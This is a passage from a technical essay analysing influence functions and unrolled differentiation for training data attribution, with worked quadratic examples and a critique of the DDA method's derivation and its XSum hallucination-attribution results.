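Repeating the ten-step run with ε = 0.01 confirms the first row. The run ends at 1.7306 instead of 1.7434, a change of −0.0128. The exact response predicts a change of −0.0129, and the influence function at θ_T predicts −0.0074.

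The response changes sign because θ falls below 1 during training. While θ is above 1, extra weight on the example speeds the descent from 5, so the run ends lower. Once θ is below 1, the same weight pulls it back up towards 1. The influence function at θ_T depends only on the current pull, so it becomes positive at step 16, just after θ passes 1. The exact response also includes all the earlier downward pushes, which shrink by only 10% per step. It stays negative until step 26, so the influence function has the wrong sign for ten steps.

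Damping cannot correct this error, because it divides the score by a larger positive number, which makes the score smaller but keeps its sign. The PBRF without damping equals the influence function at θ_T in this example, so its sign can also differ from that of the effect measured by retraining, even when the loss is quadratic and nothing is random.

Runs that end at the same parameters can also have different responses. A run that starts at 2.95 and takes five steps ends at 1.74, as does the run that starts at 5 and takes ten. The influence function gives −0.74 for both, but the exact response is −0.56 for the five-step run and −1.29 for the ten-step run. No method that uses only θ_T can distinguish the two runs.

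The response also depends on when the example appears. Suppose the number 1 gets its extra weight at only one step of the 50-step run. This contributes −0.002 to the final response if it happens at the first step, because the later steps erase nearly all of its effect, and +0.097 if it happens at the last step.

Lee and colleagues found this kind of sign change when they retrained their two-layer network without "dog", and they attribute it to stages of learning. But the one-parameter example has no stages and its exact response still changes sign, so a sign change on retraining is not enough to show that a model has begun to learn something new. The timing of the effects in the two-layer network is better evidence. The influence of one example on another peaked when the network was starting to separate a new pair of categories, and removing an example only during its peak influence changed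 the losses more than removing it at other times.

### The response settles later than the loss

By step 50 the run has removed more than 99.99% of the excess training loss, and most people would call it converged. But the exact response is still 15% below its final value of +1, while the influence function at θ_T is only 3% below. Both depend on θ_0, the influence function through θ_T, but the contribution of θ_0 is larger in the exact response by a factor of ηhT/r, which is 1.1 at step 10 and 5.6 at step 50. A small residual gradient therefore means that the influence function is close to its value at the minimum, but the actual run's response may still be some distance from its final value.

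Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, studied this delay for quadratic losses in general. They compared the derivative of the parameters after t steps with the derivative of the minimum, and found that the error can grow during an initial period, which they call the burn-in, even as the loss falls. In the example above, the response is 0 before training, which is 1 away from its limit. This error rises to 2.34 at step 8 and does not fall below 1 until step 26.

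Their bound on the error contains a factor that shrinks exponentially and one that grows in proportion to t, as in the trace T r^(T−1). It also contains the size of the derivative of the gradient at the starting point, which in the present setting is the example's gradient at θ_0. The burn-in depends on the step size. With the step size that minimises a quadratic loss fastest in the worst case, the parameters overshoot back and forth along the steepest directions, and the error of the derivative can then grow by a factor comparable to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Smaller steps avoid this growth, but the derivative eventually converges more slowly.

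Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis beyond quadratic losses. They assume that every update brings the parameters closer to a single solution by at least a factor ρ below 1. Their bound after k steps is

ρ^k × (initial error of the derivative) + k ρ^(k−1) Γ × (initial distance from the solution)

where Γ grows with how quickly the derivatives of the update change from place to place. The second part has the same form as the trace in one dimension, with the start's distance from the solution in the role of d. Because this is only an upper limit, the error need not actually grow. The assumption of a single solution also excludes most neural networks.

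Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early steps out of the differentiation, which multiplies the second part by a further power of ρ. This is good advice for tuning hyperparameters, a common use of such derivatives, because there the unrolled derivative serves only to approximate the derivative of the minimum. For an early-stopped model, the unrolled response is itself the quantity of interest. In the ten-step run, leaving out the first five steps changes the computed response from −1.29 to −0.56, which is closer to the +1 at the minimum but further from what happens when the run is repeated with a different weight.

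They also point out that starting close to the solution directly shrinks the second part. This applies to fine-tuning, since a pretrained base model is presumably closer to a good summariser than random parameters are. But fine-tuning runs are also short, so they cover less of the initial distance, and the formula alone does not show which effect is larger.

### Steep directions forget the start and flat ones keep it

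A model with many parameters has a different curvature in each direction. For a quadratic loss, the one-dimensional formula applies separately along each axis of the Hessian, provided that the example's own Hessian has the same axes. Scieur and colleagues make an equivalent assumption and report experiments suggesting that their results hold without it. In a direction with curvature h, a fraction (1 − ηh)^T of the starting distance remains after T steps. This fraction is close to 0 when the curvature is high and close to 1 when it is low.

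The table gives values for η = 0.1 and T = 50. The middle columns show the factor multiplying −g* in the exact response, the influence function, and the influence function with a damping constant of 0.2. The last column shows the size of the trace as a fraction of d for an example with average curvature (a = h).

| Curvature h | Share of the start left | Exact response | Influence function | With damping 0.2 | Trace of the start |
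| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 3.18 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.88 | 100 | 4.76 | 0.05 |

In the flattest direction, the undamped influence function is about twenty times too large because it describes where the parameter would eventually go, and 50 steps barely move it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* illustrates the same difference with a run that stops after covering most of the distance in the steep direction and little in the flat one. Its method, SOURCE, approximates the unrolled sum from a few checkpoints.

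The damping constant of 0.2 equals 1/(ηT), and adding it to the curvature roughly reproduces the effect of stopping after T steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation for a different calculation, a common method of multiplying a vector by the inverse Hessian by summing the terms of a geometric series. With step size α, stopping after J terms has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. The same series produces the first term of the response, so damping approximates the effect of early stopping on that term reasonably well, but it does not reproduce the response's dependence on the starting parameters.

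For a typical example, the trace of the starting parameters is largest in directions of intermediate curvature, around 1/(ηT). Training has erased the starting value in much steeper directions, while in much flatter ones the starting value persists but the example has little curvature of its own, so its gradient hardly depends on the parameter's value. The trace can still be large in a flat direction if the example has unusually high curvature there. The starting parameters can also have an effect in steep directions if the example's Hessian and the average Hessian have different eigenvectors, because the remaining distance along a flat direction then keeps changing the example's gradient along a steep one.

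Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, trained a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 parameters on small images of digits until the training loss was close to zero. They then computed the derivative of all the final parameters with respect to all the initial ones. In about 3,000 directions in parameter space, a small change to the initial parameters appeared almost unchanged in the final parameters. Training shrank the change in about 750 directions and magnified it in about 500, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

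The same derivative describes what later steps do to the change a training example makes at the first step, because they act on it just as they would on a change to the starting parameters. The quadratic example has no magnified directions, because later steps never enlarge an earlier change on a convex loss with a stable step size. In a network they can, so an example seen early may have a larger effect than the same example seen late.

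Moving the trained network's parameters along the 3,000 unchanged directions had almost no effect on its predictions for ordinary test images, although it did affect predictions for white noise and for images with inverted colours. Training also moved the parameters very little along these directions, so training examples push them only weakly that way. A user could probably ignore these directions when explaining the network's behaviour on familiar inputs, but would need to consider them when investigating its behaviour on strange inputs.

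Flat directions can still matter. Wang and colleagues computed influence scores for two image classifiers using only the directions whose curvature exceeded a limit, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The linear datamodeling score was clearly lower when they kept only the steepest directions. This result is compatible with Belrose and Scherlis's if the directions that Belrose and Scherlis found unchanged are mostly ones the data do not constrain at all, while Wang and colleagues' improvement came from directions the data constrain weakly. A short training run also leaves much of the starting parameters' influence in place along weakly constrained directions.

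### When there are many minima

In the one-dimensional example, the effect of θ_0 disappears if training runs long enough. When the loss has many minima, θ_0 still matters after convergence because it determines which minimum the run reaches.

The simplest case is linear regression with more parameters than training examples, where many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. The gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of its input, so gradient descent can move the parameters only along linear combinations of the training inputs. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that the component of θ_0 orthogonal to the training inputs therefore does not change. As a result, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to θ_0, as *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) shows.

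The same holds when training uses one example at a time. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves it with an identity that is true of every perfect solution w:

‖w − θ_0‖² = ‖w − θ_T‖² + a sum that does not depend on w

As training converges, the first term on the right is smallest for the solution the run is approaching. The sum is the same for all solutions, so that solution is also the closest to θ_0. Bae and colleagues use this property to explain the warm-start gap, since retraining from θ_0 and further training from θ_T each end at the minimum nearest to their own starting point.

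In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that the unrolled response in such cases approaches the influence function plus a component in the completely flat directions. Their theorem requires the run to settle at a local minimum, with step sizes that shrink over time but sum to infinity, though it does not require a convex loss. The flat component depends on the path of the run and may never settle. It is zero for linear and logistic regression, where no example moves the parameters in a flat direction. In a regression task with data about concrete, the predictions of the unrolled response and the influence function reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component made almost no difference to the predictions. This supports using influence functions after long training, but offers less support for using them on a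 language model fine-tuned for a few epochs, which is far from the limit that the theorem describes.

Even at that limit, a derivative can miss the effect of deleting an example. A model might have two parameters, θ_1 and θ_2, and a single training example that requires them to add up to 2. The output of interest is θ_1. Gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its start, so it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (3, 1) to (2, 0). Without the example, the parameters stay where they started. The example therefore raises θ_1 from 0 to 1 in the first case and lowers it from 3 to 2 in the second. Adding examples that involve only other parameters would change neither result.

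The influence function at the minimum is zero in both cases because the model fits the example perfectly, so the example's gradient is zero. The unrolled response also tends to zero as the number of steps grows. After five steps of size 0.1, it is +0.41 for the first start and −0.41 for the second, with the right sign in both cases, but after 50 steps both values are below 0.001 in size. Given enough steps, any positive weight on the example leads to the same perfect fit, so a small change in weight has no effect. Deletion sets the weight to zero, which removes the only constraint on the sum of the parameters, so the sum stays at its starting value.

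With g* = 0, the first term of the response vanishes, leaving only the part that depends on the initial parameters. The same is true of any quadratic problem in which the model can fit every training example exactly. There, stopping early preserves information that a derivative taken at convergence would lose, but all of that information depends on the initial parameters.

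## The effective gradient: a correction term for the starting parameters

Wu and colleagues bring the starting parameters into the influence score through one extra gradient. Where the usual formula has the training example's gradient at the final parameters, they put

∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T) − W ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_0)

This difference is the effective gradient. The bias coefficient W sets how much of the example's gradient at the base model to subtract. The rationale is that a base model brings biases from pretraining into the fine-tuning run, and these distort the scores of a model that has not reached a minimum. The correction is far less demanding than the unrolled response because it needs only one more gradient per training example, computed at the base model, which anyone who fine-tunes a model already has.

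### The derivation in Appendix B

The derivation starts from the ordinary gradient descent rule, in which each step subtracts η times a gradient. It then writes the final parameters under extra weight ε on example z_t as

θ_T(ε) ≈ θ_T − εη [∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T) − W ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_0)]

This treats the run as a single step with one push at the end, whereas the unrolled response adds up pushes from all T steps.

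Taking the single step literally gives a different formula, which does not subtract one gradient from another. In their main text, Wu and colleagues write the whole run as one update, θ_T = θ_0 − U ∇R, where U is a matrix. (They also call this matrix W, but it is not the bias coefficient.) They do not specify where the gradient is evaluated. If it is evaluated at θ_0, then adding ε ℓ(z_t, θ) to the loss and differentiating gives −U ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_0), so the response depends only on the initial gradient. If it is evaluated at θ_T and the loss is quadratic, the same calculation gives −(U⁻¹ + H)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T), which is an influence function with U⁻¹ in place of damping and no initial gradient.

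The appendix introduces the effective gradient as one that takes the initial state into account, and defines it as a difference. It describes W as the extent to which the initial gradient influences the current step. Nothing before the definition implies that the initial gradient should have a negative sign.

The next line replaces the step size η with the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. Wu and colleagues justify this by comparing gradient descent with Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by H⁻¹, but they claim only that the two roughly agree in the final stages of optimisation. This weakens the argument, because the correction is meant for models that stopped earlier. The step size is also a single number, so it can equal H⁻¹ only if the loss curves equally in every direction. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* shows that plain gradient descent does produce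 an inverse Hessian, but only when many steps are added up, and only in directions where training has had time to converge.

The replacement also undermines the correction it is supposed to support. If η were 1/h, a single step from any θ_0 would reach the minimum of a quadratic loss. The final parameters would then not depend on θ_0, so the right value of W would be zero.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but Wu and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step and rescales each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients. Under AdamW, the effect of extra weight on an example is not just −εη times a gradient. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed the training path once with the gradient descent formula and once with the actual AdamW updates, then compared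 both with retraining. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.48 for the gradient descent formula and 0.84 for the AdamW version. For Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on instructions at 2 × 10⁻⁶, it was 0.20 against 0.34. They did not test the effective gradient, but it starts from the same gradient descent rule.

The last line drops the Hessian, which leaves

−∇f(z_e, θ_T) · [∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T) − W ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_0)]

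Wu and colleagues make a sign error when they rewrite this result. They define the simplified influence function as IF = −∇ℓ. Equation 7 of their main text has the bracket above, but Equation 8 replaces each ∇ℓ with IF and keeps the minus sign in front, which reverses the sign of the whole score. Implementing Equation 8 literally would therefore rank the examples backwards. The error does not affect the relative weight of the two gradients, and their final formula combines complete influence scores with the correct sign.

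### Evidence on dropping the Hessian

Wu and colleagues cite three papers for the claim that the Hessian hardly affects influence scores, but none of them is good evidence for it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints. On a set of small photographs with 10% of the labels changed, TracIn put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions put fewer than half there. But TracIn used checkpoints from much of the training run and the influence functions used only the final model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the Hessian's effect. TracIn also estimates a different quantity, the total change in test loss over the training steps that used the example.

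*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) developed a faster way to invert the Hessian and introduced the identity matrix as a simpler replacement for it. The paper reports that its Hessian-based scores were about as accurate as TracIn's or better, which is weak support at most. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (Anand, Tan and Minakova, 2023) compared five scores, including TracIn, for deciding which examples to remove from a language dataset. None of the five uses the Hessian of the training loss.

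More direct tests support keeping some curvature, particularly early in training. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images of digits, computed influence scores with five versions of the Hessian from exact to crude, and compared the scores with about 5,000 retrained models per setting. The more accurate versions generally had the higher linear datamodeling score, and the differences narrowed as training approached convergence. Replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the drop in score between the best and crudest versions after 10 epochs, and 5% after 1,000. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out a part of the curvature that depends on the model's remaining errors, which are large early in training. The networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues did not test leaving out the Hessian.

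In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared gradient similarity with two methods that use an approximate Hessian, on GPT-2-type models trained from scratch. They removed every training sentence with a certain grammatical pattern, or every sentence supporting a certain fact, and trained a second model without them. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, then checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences near the top. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods, while one Hessian method did best on grammar and the other on facts. These models were pretrained rather than fine-tuned, and the paper also cites earlier work in which gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC. So dropping the Hessian may do little harm in some fine-tuning runs, but it is a separate approximation that needs its own justification.

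### Testing the correction on a quadratic loss

The formula may still be useful even if its derivation is weak. The quadratic loss with one parameter can serve as a test because its response can be computed exactly. As before, the calculations in the rest of this section are original to this text.

As before, the average loss has curvature h, the run starts at a distance d from the minimum, and each step multiplies that distance by r = 1 − ηh. The example has gradient g* at the minimum and curvature a. Write g_0 for its gradient at θ_0 and g_T for its gradient at θ_T. Then

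g_0 = g* + a d

g_T = g* + a r^T d

Multiplying the first line by r^T and subtracting it from the second removes d:

**g_T − r^T g_0 = (1 − r^T) g\***

With W = r^T, the effective gradient points in exactly the direction of the gradient at the minimum, although neither checkpoint is at the minimum. This works because the gradient of a quadratic loss changes linearly along a line, so the effective gradient can extrapolate from its values at θ_0 and θ_T to θ*. The correct W is the fraction of the initial distance to θ* that remains at θ_T.

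In the example with the number 1, which starts at θ_0 = 5, the initial gradient is 4 and the gradient after ten steps is 0.74. With W = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, the effective gradient is 0.74 − 1.39 = −0.65, so the corrected influence is +0.65, compared with +1 at the minimum. These differ by a factor of 1 − r^T, which is the same for every example and so does not affect their ranking. The uncorrected influence function at θ_T gives −0.74, which has the wrong sign, so the corrected score is a much better estimate of the influence at the minimum. Before training begins, at T = 0, the correct W is 1 and the two gradients are equal, so the score is zero, as it should be for an example that has not yet been used.

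In the ten-step run, the correction makes the score a worse estimate of the example's effect. The exact response is −1.29, but the correction moves the score from −0.74 to +0.65, which has the wrong sign. The corrected score keeps only the first term of the exact response and removes the second, which reflects the starting parameters and is three times as large in magnitude in this run.

Removing the trace can also change the order of two examples. A second example is the number 2.5 with the loss (θ − 2.5)²/10, whose curvature is a fifth of that for the number 1. After ten steps its exact response is −0.06, so it lowered the parameter less than the number 1 did. The uncorrected scores, +0.15 for 2.5 and −0.74 for 1, keep this order, but the corrected scores, +0.33 and +0.65, reverse it.

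### The initial gradient enters the run's response with a plus sign

To see what correction the actual run calls for, write its exact response in terms of the same two gradients. The trace of the start is −ηT r^(T−1) a d, and subtracting the formulas for g_0 and g_T gives a d = (g_0 − g_T)/(1 − r^T). Substituting this, the response becomes

u_T = −(1/h) [g_T − r^T g_0 + c (g_0 − g_T)]

with c = ηhT r^(T−1)/(1 − r^T)

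The first two terms in the bracket are the effective gradient with W = r^T. The term with c puts back what the effective gradient took out. Collecting terms gives

**u_T = −(1/h) [(1 − c) g_T + (c − r^T) g_0]**

The weight on the initial gradient is c − r^T. It is positive whenever the step size is small enough that training does not overshoot, which means 0 < ηh < 1. Multiplying c > r^T by (1 − r^T)/r^(T−1), which is positive, turns it into

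ηhT > r (1 − r^T)

Bernoulli's inequality states that (1 − x)^T ≥ 1 − Tx for x between 0 and 1 and any whole number T of at least 1. With x = ηh, it gives 1 − r^T ≤ ηhT. Since r is less than 1, multiplying the left side by r makes it strictly smaller, which proves the claim.

A more intuitive argument gives the same result. Every step pushes the parameter against the example's current gradient, and later steps shrink that push without reversing it. On a quadratic loss, each of these gradients lies between g_0 and g_T, so it is a mixture of the two with no negative weights. The first step uses g_0 itself. The total weight on g_0 therefore cannot be negative when the pushes are added up.

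The table shows both weights for the number 1, with h = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Steps | W that recovers the minimum (r^T) | Score with that W | Exact response | Weight on g_T in exact response | Weight on g_0 in exact response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.35 | +0.65 | −1.29 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.12 | +0.88 | −0.47 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.04 | +0.96 | +0.25 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
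| 50 | 0.005 | +0.99 | +0.85 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

After one step, the response depends only on the initial gradient, as the one-step picture predicts when taken literally. For the effective gradient to be proportional to the exact response, W would have to be negative (−0.61 after ten steps and −0.02 after fifty), which means adding the initial gradient.

The proof covers only a quadratic loss with small steps. If ηh is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum, and the initial gradient can have a negative weight, such as −2.25 after two steps with ηh = 1.5. In a neural network, later steps can also rotate or magnify an early update. The weight could therefore be negative in some directions of a real network, but Appendix B does not identify those directions or give a reason to expect them to dominate.

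### Influence at convergence and influence in the run

With the right W, the effective gradient gives the effect an example would have if training continued to the minimum. Finding the effect it had in the actual run requires the unrolled response. The unrolled response depends on the starting parameters, but this dependence is part of the effect being measured rather than a bias.

Wu and colleagues aim to bring influence functions closer to the theoretical conditions of empirical risk minimisation, and extrapolating to θ* does that in the quadratic case. But they also describe leave-one-out retraining as the usual standard for attribution methods, and with a fixed recipe, retraining measures what happened in the run. A method can therefore do better by one standard and worse by the other.

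Deng and colleagues define an example's influence in terms of the training run, without reference to a minimum of the loss. Their definition follows the one by Hara and colleagues, but leaves the example out of only one update, so an example used in several updates has a separate value for each.

Explaining why the finished XSum summariser wrote "China" requires measuring influence in the actual training run, including any effect of LLaMA2-7B-Chat's starting parameters. The influence at convergence is more useful for deciding which articles to keep for a much longer run. The two influences may even have opposite signs, as they do for the number 1 after ten steps.

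### W must shrink with training and can differ between examples

In one dimension, the correct W for the question about convergence is r^T, which falls towards zero as training proceeds, so a fixed W does more harm the longer training lasts. The correct value after ten steps is 0.35. Keeping that value until step fifty would give the number 1 a score of +2.37, whereas its influence at the minimum is +1 and its uncorrected score is already +0.97.

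At W = 1 the gradient at the minimum, g*, cancels out, and the effective gradient is g_T − g_0 = a (θ_T − θ_0). Any two examples with the same curvature then get the same score, as the numbers 1 and −100 would under the squared loss of the original example. The effective gradient now measures only how much the example's gradient changed during training. In a neural network that change may still be informative, but in the quadratic case it doesn't show which way the example pulls the minimum.

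The matrix U in the main text of Wu and colleagues' paper does not give the value of W either. For the quadratic loss, the factor that converts the initial average gradient into the total parameter change over the run is (1 − r^T)/h. With h = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor grows from 0.1 after one step to 0.65 after ten and approaches 1, while the correct W falls from 0.9 to 0.35 and approaches zero.

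With many parameters, the share of the starting distance that remains after training differs by direction. Training multiplies the vector θ_0 − θ* by the matrix M = (I − ηH)^T, where T is the number of steps. If the example's Hessian has the same axes as the average Hessian, then W = M removes the starting parameters from the effective gradient. With a step size of 0.1 and fifty steps, W is 0.005 along a direction with curvature 1 and 0.95 along a direction with curvature 0.01, so no single number is close to both.

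Dropping the Hessian then causes a problem that it would not cause at a minimum. Setting W = M leaves (I − M) g*, which keeps 99.5% of the gradient along the steep direction and only 4.9% along the flat one. The inverse Hessian would divide these by 1 and 0.01, so the flat direction would count about five times as much as the steep one, as in the first term of the exact response. Without the inverse Hessian, the flat direction counts about a twentieth as much. A more accurate W therefore increases the error from omitting the Hessian in directions where training has barely moved the parameters.

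If the example's Hessian, H_t, has different axes from the average Hessian, W depends on the example as well. To remove the starting parameters, it must satisfy

W H_t (θ_0 − θ*) = H_t M (θ_0 − θ*)

In linear regression with two parameters, the gradient of an example with input x is x times the prediction error, so a single number W is enough for each example. The right W is the final distance between the model's prediction for x and the prediction at the minimum, divided by the initial distance. Suppose the two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, and each parameter starts 5 above its value at the minimum. After fifty steps, the right W is 0.005 for the input (1, 0), 0.95 for (0, 1) and 0.48 for (1, 1).

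The right W can be negative when the question is about the converged model. If the second parameter starts 4 below its minimum instead of 5 above, the model's initial prediction for the input (1, 1) is 1 too high. Training quickly corrects the first parameter but barely changes the second, so after fifty steps the prediction is 3.78 too low. The right W is therefore −3.78. Subtracting any positive multiple of the initial gradient would move this example's score further from the score given by the gradient at the minimum.

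A full matrix W for a model with seven billion parameters would have as many entries as the Hessian and might have to change from one XSum article to the next. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that computing it would be very difficult and replace it with a single number, β, which they set by hand.

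## Subtracting the base model's score and averaging over checkpoints

Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA), the method Wu and colleagues ran on language models, uses the base model more simply than their derivation does. It computes a full gradient-similarity score at the base model and subtracts that score, without any β. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fine-tune the base model for N epochs and save a checkpoint after each one.
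2. At each checkpoint θ_i, compute every training example's score, −∇f(z_e, θ_i) · ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_i), and average the N scores. Wu and colleagues call this denoising.
3. Compute the same score at θ_0 and subtract it from the average. They call this debiasing.
4. Do this once for correct outputs and once for hallucinated ones, meaning outputs that contradict the source article. Subtract the hallucinated score from the correct score and rank the training examples from highest to lowest.

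The altered XSum summaries should have strongly negative scores for a hallucinated output, so subtracting those scores moves the summaries towards the top of the ranking.

The debiasing step is not the correction that the derivation produced. With the sign error fixed, Equation 9 of the paper is

−∇f(z_e, θ_T) · [∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T) − β ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_0)]

Here the test example's gradient always comes from the final parameters. With a single checkpoint, Equation 11, which defines DDA, is

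−∇f(z_e, θ_T) · ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T) + ∇f(z_e, θ_0) · ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_0)

The second term now uses the base model for both gradients and has a weight of 1. Even at β = 1, the two formulas differ by [∇f(z_e, θ_0) − ∇f(z_e, θ_T)] · ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_0). This difference could be large. The base model gives "China" a very low probability in a summary of an article about England, so the loss on that word has a large gradient. After fine-tuning, the model generates "China" in the summary, and the gradient is probably much smaller.

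The second term in Equation 11 also does not depend on the training run. It measures how similar the base model's gradients are for the two texts, so anyone could compute it before fine-tuning.

A weight of 1 has no special meaning when the two scores come from different checkpoints. If both gradients were twice as long at the base model as at a later checkpoint, their dot product would be four times as large for the same angle between them, and the base model's score would dominate the difference. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing influence scores from different checkpoints for a related reason. The test gradient, the training gradient and the curvature all change between checkpoints, so a difference between two scores has no single cause and their magnitudes are not directly comparable. DDA may still rank examples well, but its scores are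 not estimates of how much an example changed the model.

### Contrastive error attribution

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) is the source of both the comparison of correct and hallucinated outputs and the swapped entities in XSum. Its method is meant to find the training examples behind false statements in generated summaries. An ordinary influence score finds examples that made the false summary more likely, but many of those examples made every summary of that kind more likely, including the correct one. The method therefore scores each training example against both versions and takes the difference. In two-class classification, the second score would add little, because raising the probability of one class lowers the other. A language model can produce many different summaries, so making the correct one more likely doesn't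 necessarily make the false one less likely.

Their method, contrastive error attribution (CEA), estimates this difference without computing a gradient for every training example. For each swap, they corrected five false summaries by putting the original entity back. They then trained one copy of the model for three steps on the corrected summaries and another for three steps on the false ones. A training example's score is its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second. An altered summary with "China" in place of "England" becomes harder for the first copy to predict and easier for the second, so it gets a high score. Finally, they trained a small classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest and used it to rank the whole training set.

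Ladhak and colleagues tested CEA on BART-base, a much smaller model than those in the DDA experiments. They measured the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is stricter when planted examples are rare because it falls quickly if many clean examples rank near the top. For the swap of London for Belfast, they removed parts of the method in turn.

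| Method | Area under precision-recall curve | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CEA | 96.40 | 99.72 |
| CEA without the classifier | 86.47 | 98.99 |
| CEA without the classifier or the contrast | 17.72 | 92.68 |
| TracIn | 2.05 | 68.93 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.83 | 99.68 |

The contrast mattered most. With neither the contrast nor the classifier, the AUC was still 92.68, but the stricter measure fell to 17.72. AUC can stay above 90 despite a poor ranking at the top because only 0.6% of the training examples contained this swap. A method can rank most of the clean examples below the planted ones and still place several thousand above them.

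### Results on three models of seven billion parameters

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on XSum with four swaps in the training summaries: England to China, Wales to Scotland, Australia to France, and London to Belfast. They report 1,000 samples for each type of hallucination. They gave the fine-tuned models articles from the XSum test set and collected 50 correct and 50 hallucinated outputs. They checked how highly each attribution method ranked the altered training summaries.

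They measured the AUC and a quantity they call R@500, or recall in the top 500. Their formula divides the number of matching examples in the top 500 by 500, so it measures precision. DDA's reported value of 71% could not be recall, because the top 500 can contain at most 50% of the 1,000 planted examples.

The comparison included three gradient-based methods (CEA, renormalised TracIn, and TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection) and BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives more weight to rare words. The table shows the AUC averaged over the four swaps.

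| Method | LLaMA2 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renormalised TracIn | 57.4 | 58.4 | 56.6 |
| TRAK | 58.0 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| CEA | 58.9 | 62.8 | 69.3 |
| BM25 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| DDA | 91.6 | 89.9 | 87.2 |

For LLaMA2 and the swap of England for China, DDA had an AUC of 93.49, compared with 78.39 for BM25 and 60.75 for TracIn. Their precision in the top 500 was 71.0%, 50.8% and 24.2%, respectively. DDA had the highest AUC for all twelve combinations of model and swap. Its lead was narrowest on Mistral with England and China, where its AUC was 83.76 and BM25's was 78.39. The average AUC of 91.64 in the abstract covers only the four LLaMA2 results, and the mean of all twelve is about 89.6.

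A precision of 71% is high, since a random ranking of the full training set would put about two or three matching examples in the top 500. But an AUC of 93.49 means that the average planted example ranks below roughly 13,000 clean ones. DDA would therefore be more useful for identifying the kind of example that caused an error than for removing every such example.

The margin over CEA is less reliable. For England and China, Ladhak and colleagues report an AUC of 97.79 for CEA with BART, while Wu and colleagues report 59.36 with LLaMA2. BM25 also did worse in the later test, falling from 87.61 to 78.39. BM25 does not use the model, so its drop must come from the altered data, the test outputs or how performance was measured. CEA's much larger drop could have the same causes, or CEA might need different settings for a model of LLaMA2's size, since Ladhak and colleagues had tuned its number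 of steps and learning rate on BART.

BM25's lead over the other gradient-based methods is less surprising, since it also had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than TracIn for every swap tested by Ladhak and colleagues. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the wider evidence as conflicting, with BM25 ahead of gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and behind on others. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that no method was best on all their tasks and that results depended on the design of each evaluation. DDA's results come from one dataset and one kind of planted error, so they don't show how it would rank elsewhere.

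No other group appears to have published a replication of DDA, and later tests of the same kind have left it out. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted harmful replies, backdoors (phrases that trigger a hidden behaviour) and false facts in the fine-tuning data of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared their own method, RepT, with six baselines, which did not include DDA. On Llama-2-7B, TracIn had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.117 for the harmful replies and 0.062 for the backdoor, while RepT reached 1.000 on both. RepT compares the model's internal activations for two texts, along with the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations, and uses only the fine-tuned model. So, at least for these tasks, a method can find planted data without correcting for the starting parameters.

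### How much each step contributes

Wu and colleagues removed the subtraction and the averaging in separate tests on LLaMA2 with England and China.

| Version | Precision in top 500 | Precision in top 1,000 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full DDA | 71.0 | 68.8 | 93.49 |
| One checkpoint (epoch 5) instead of the average of ten | 45.8 | 47.6 | 84.78 |
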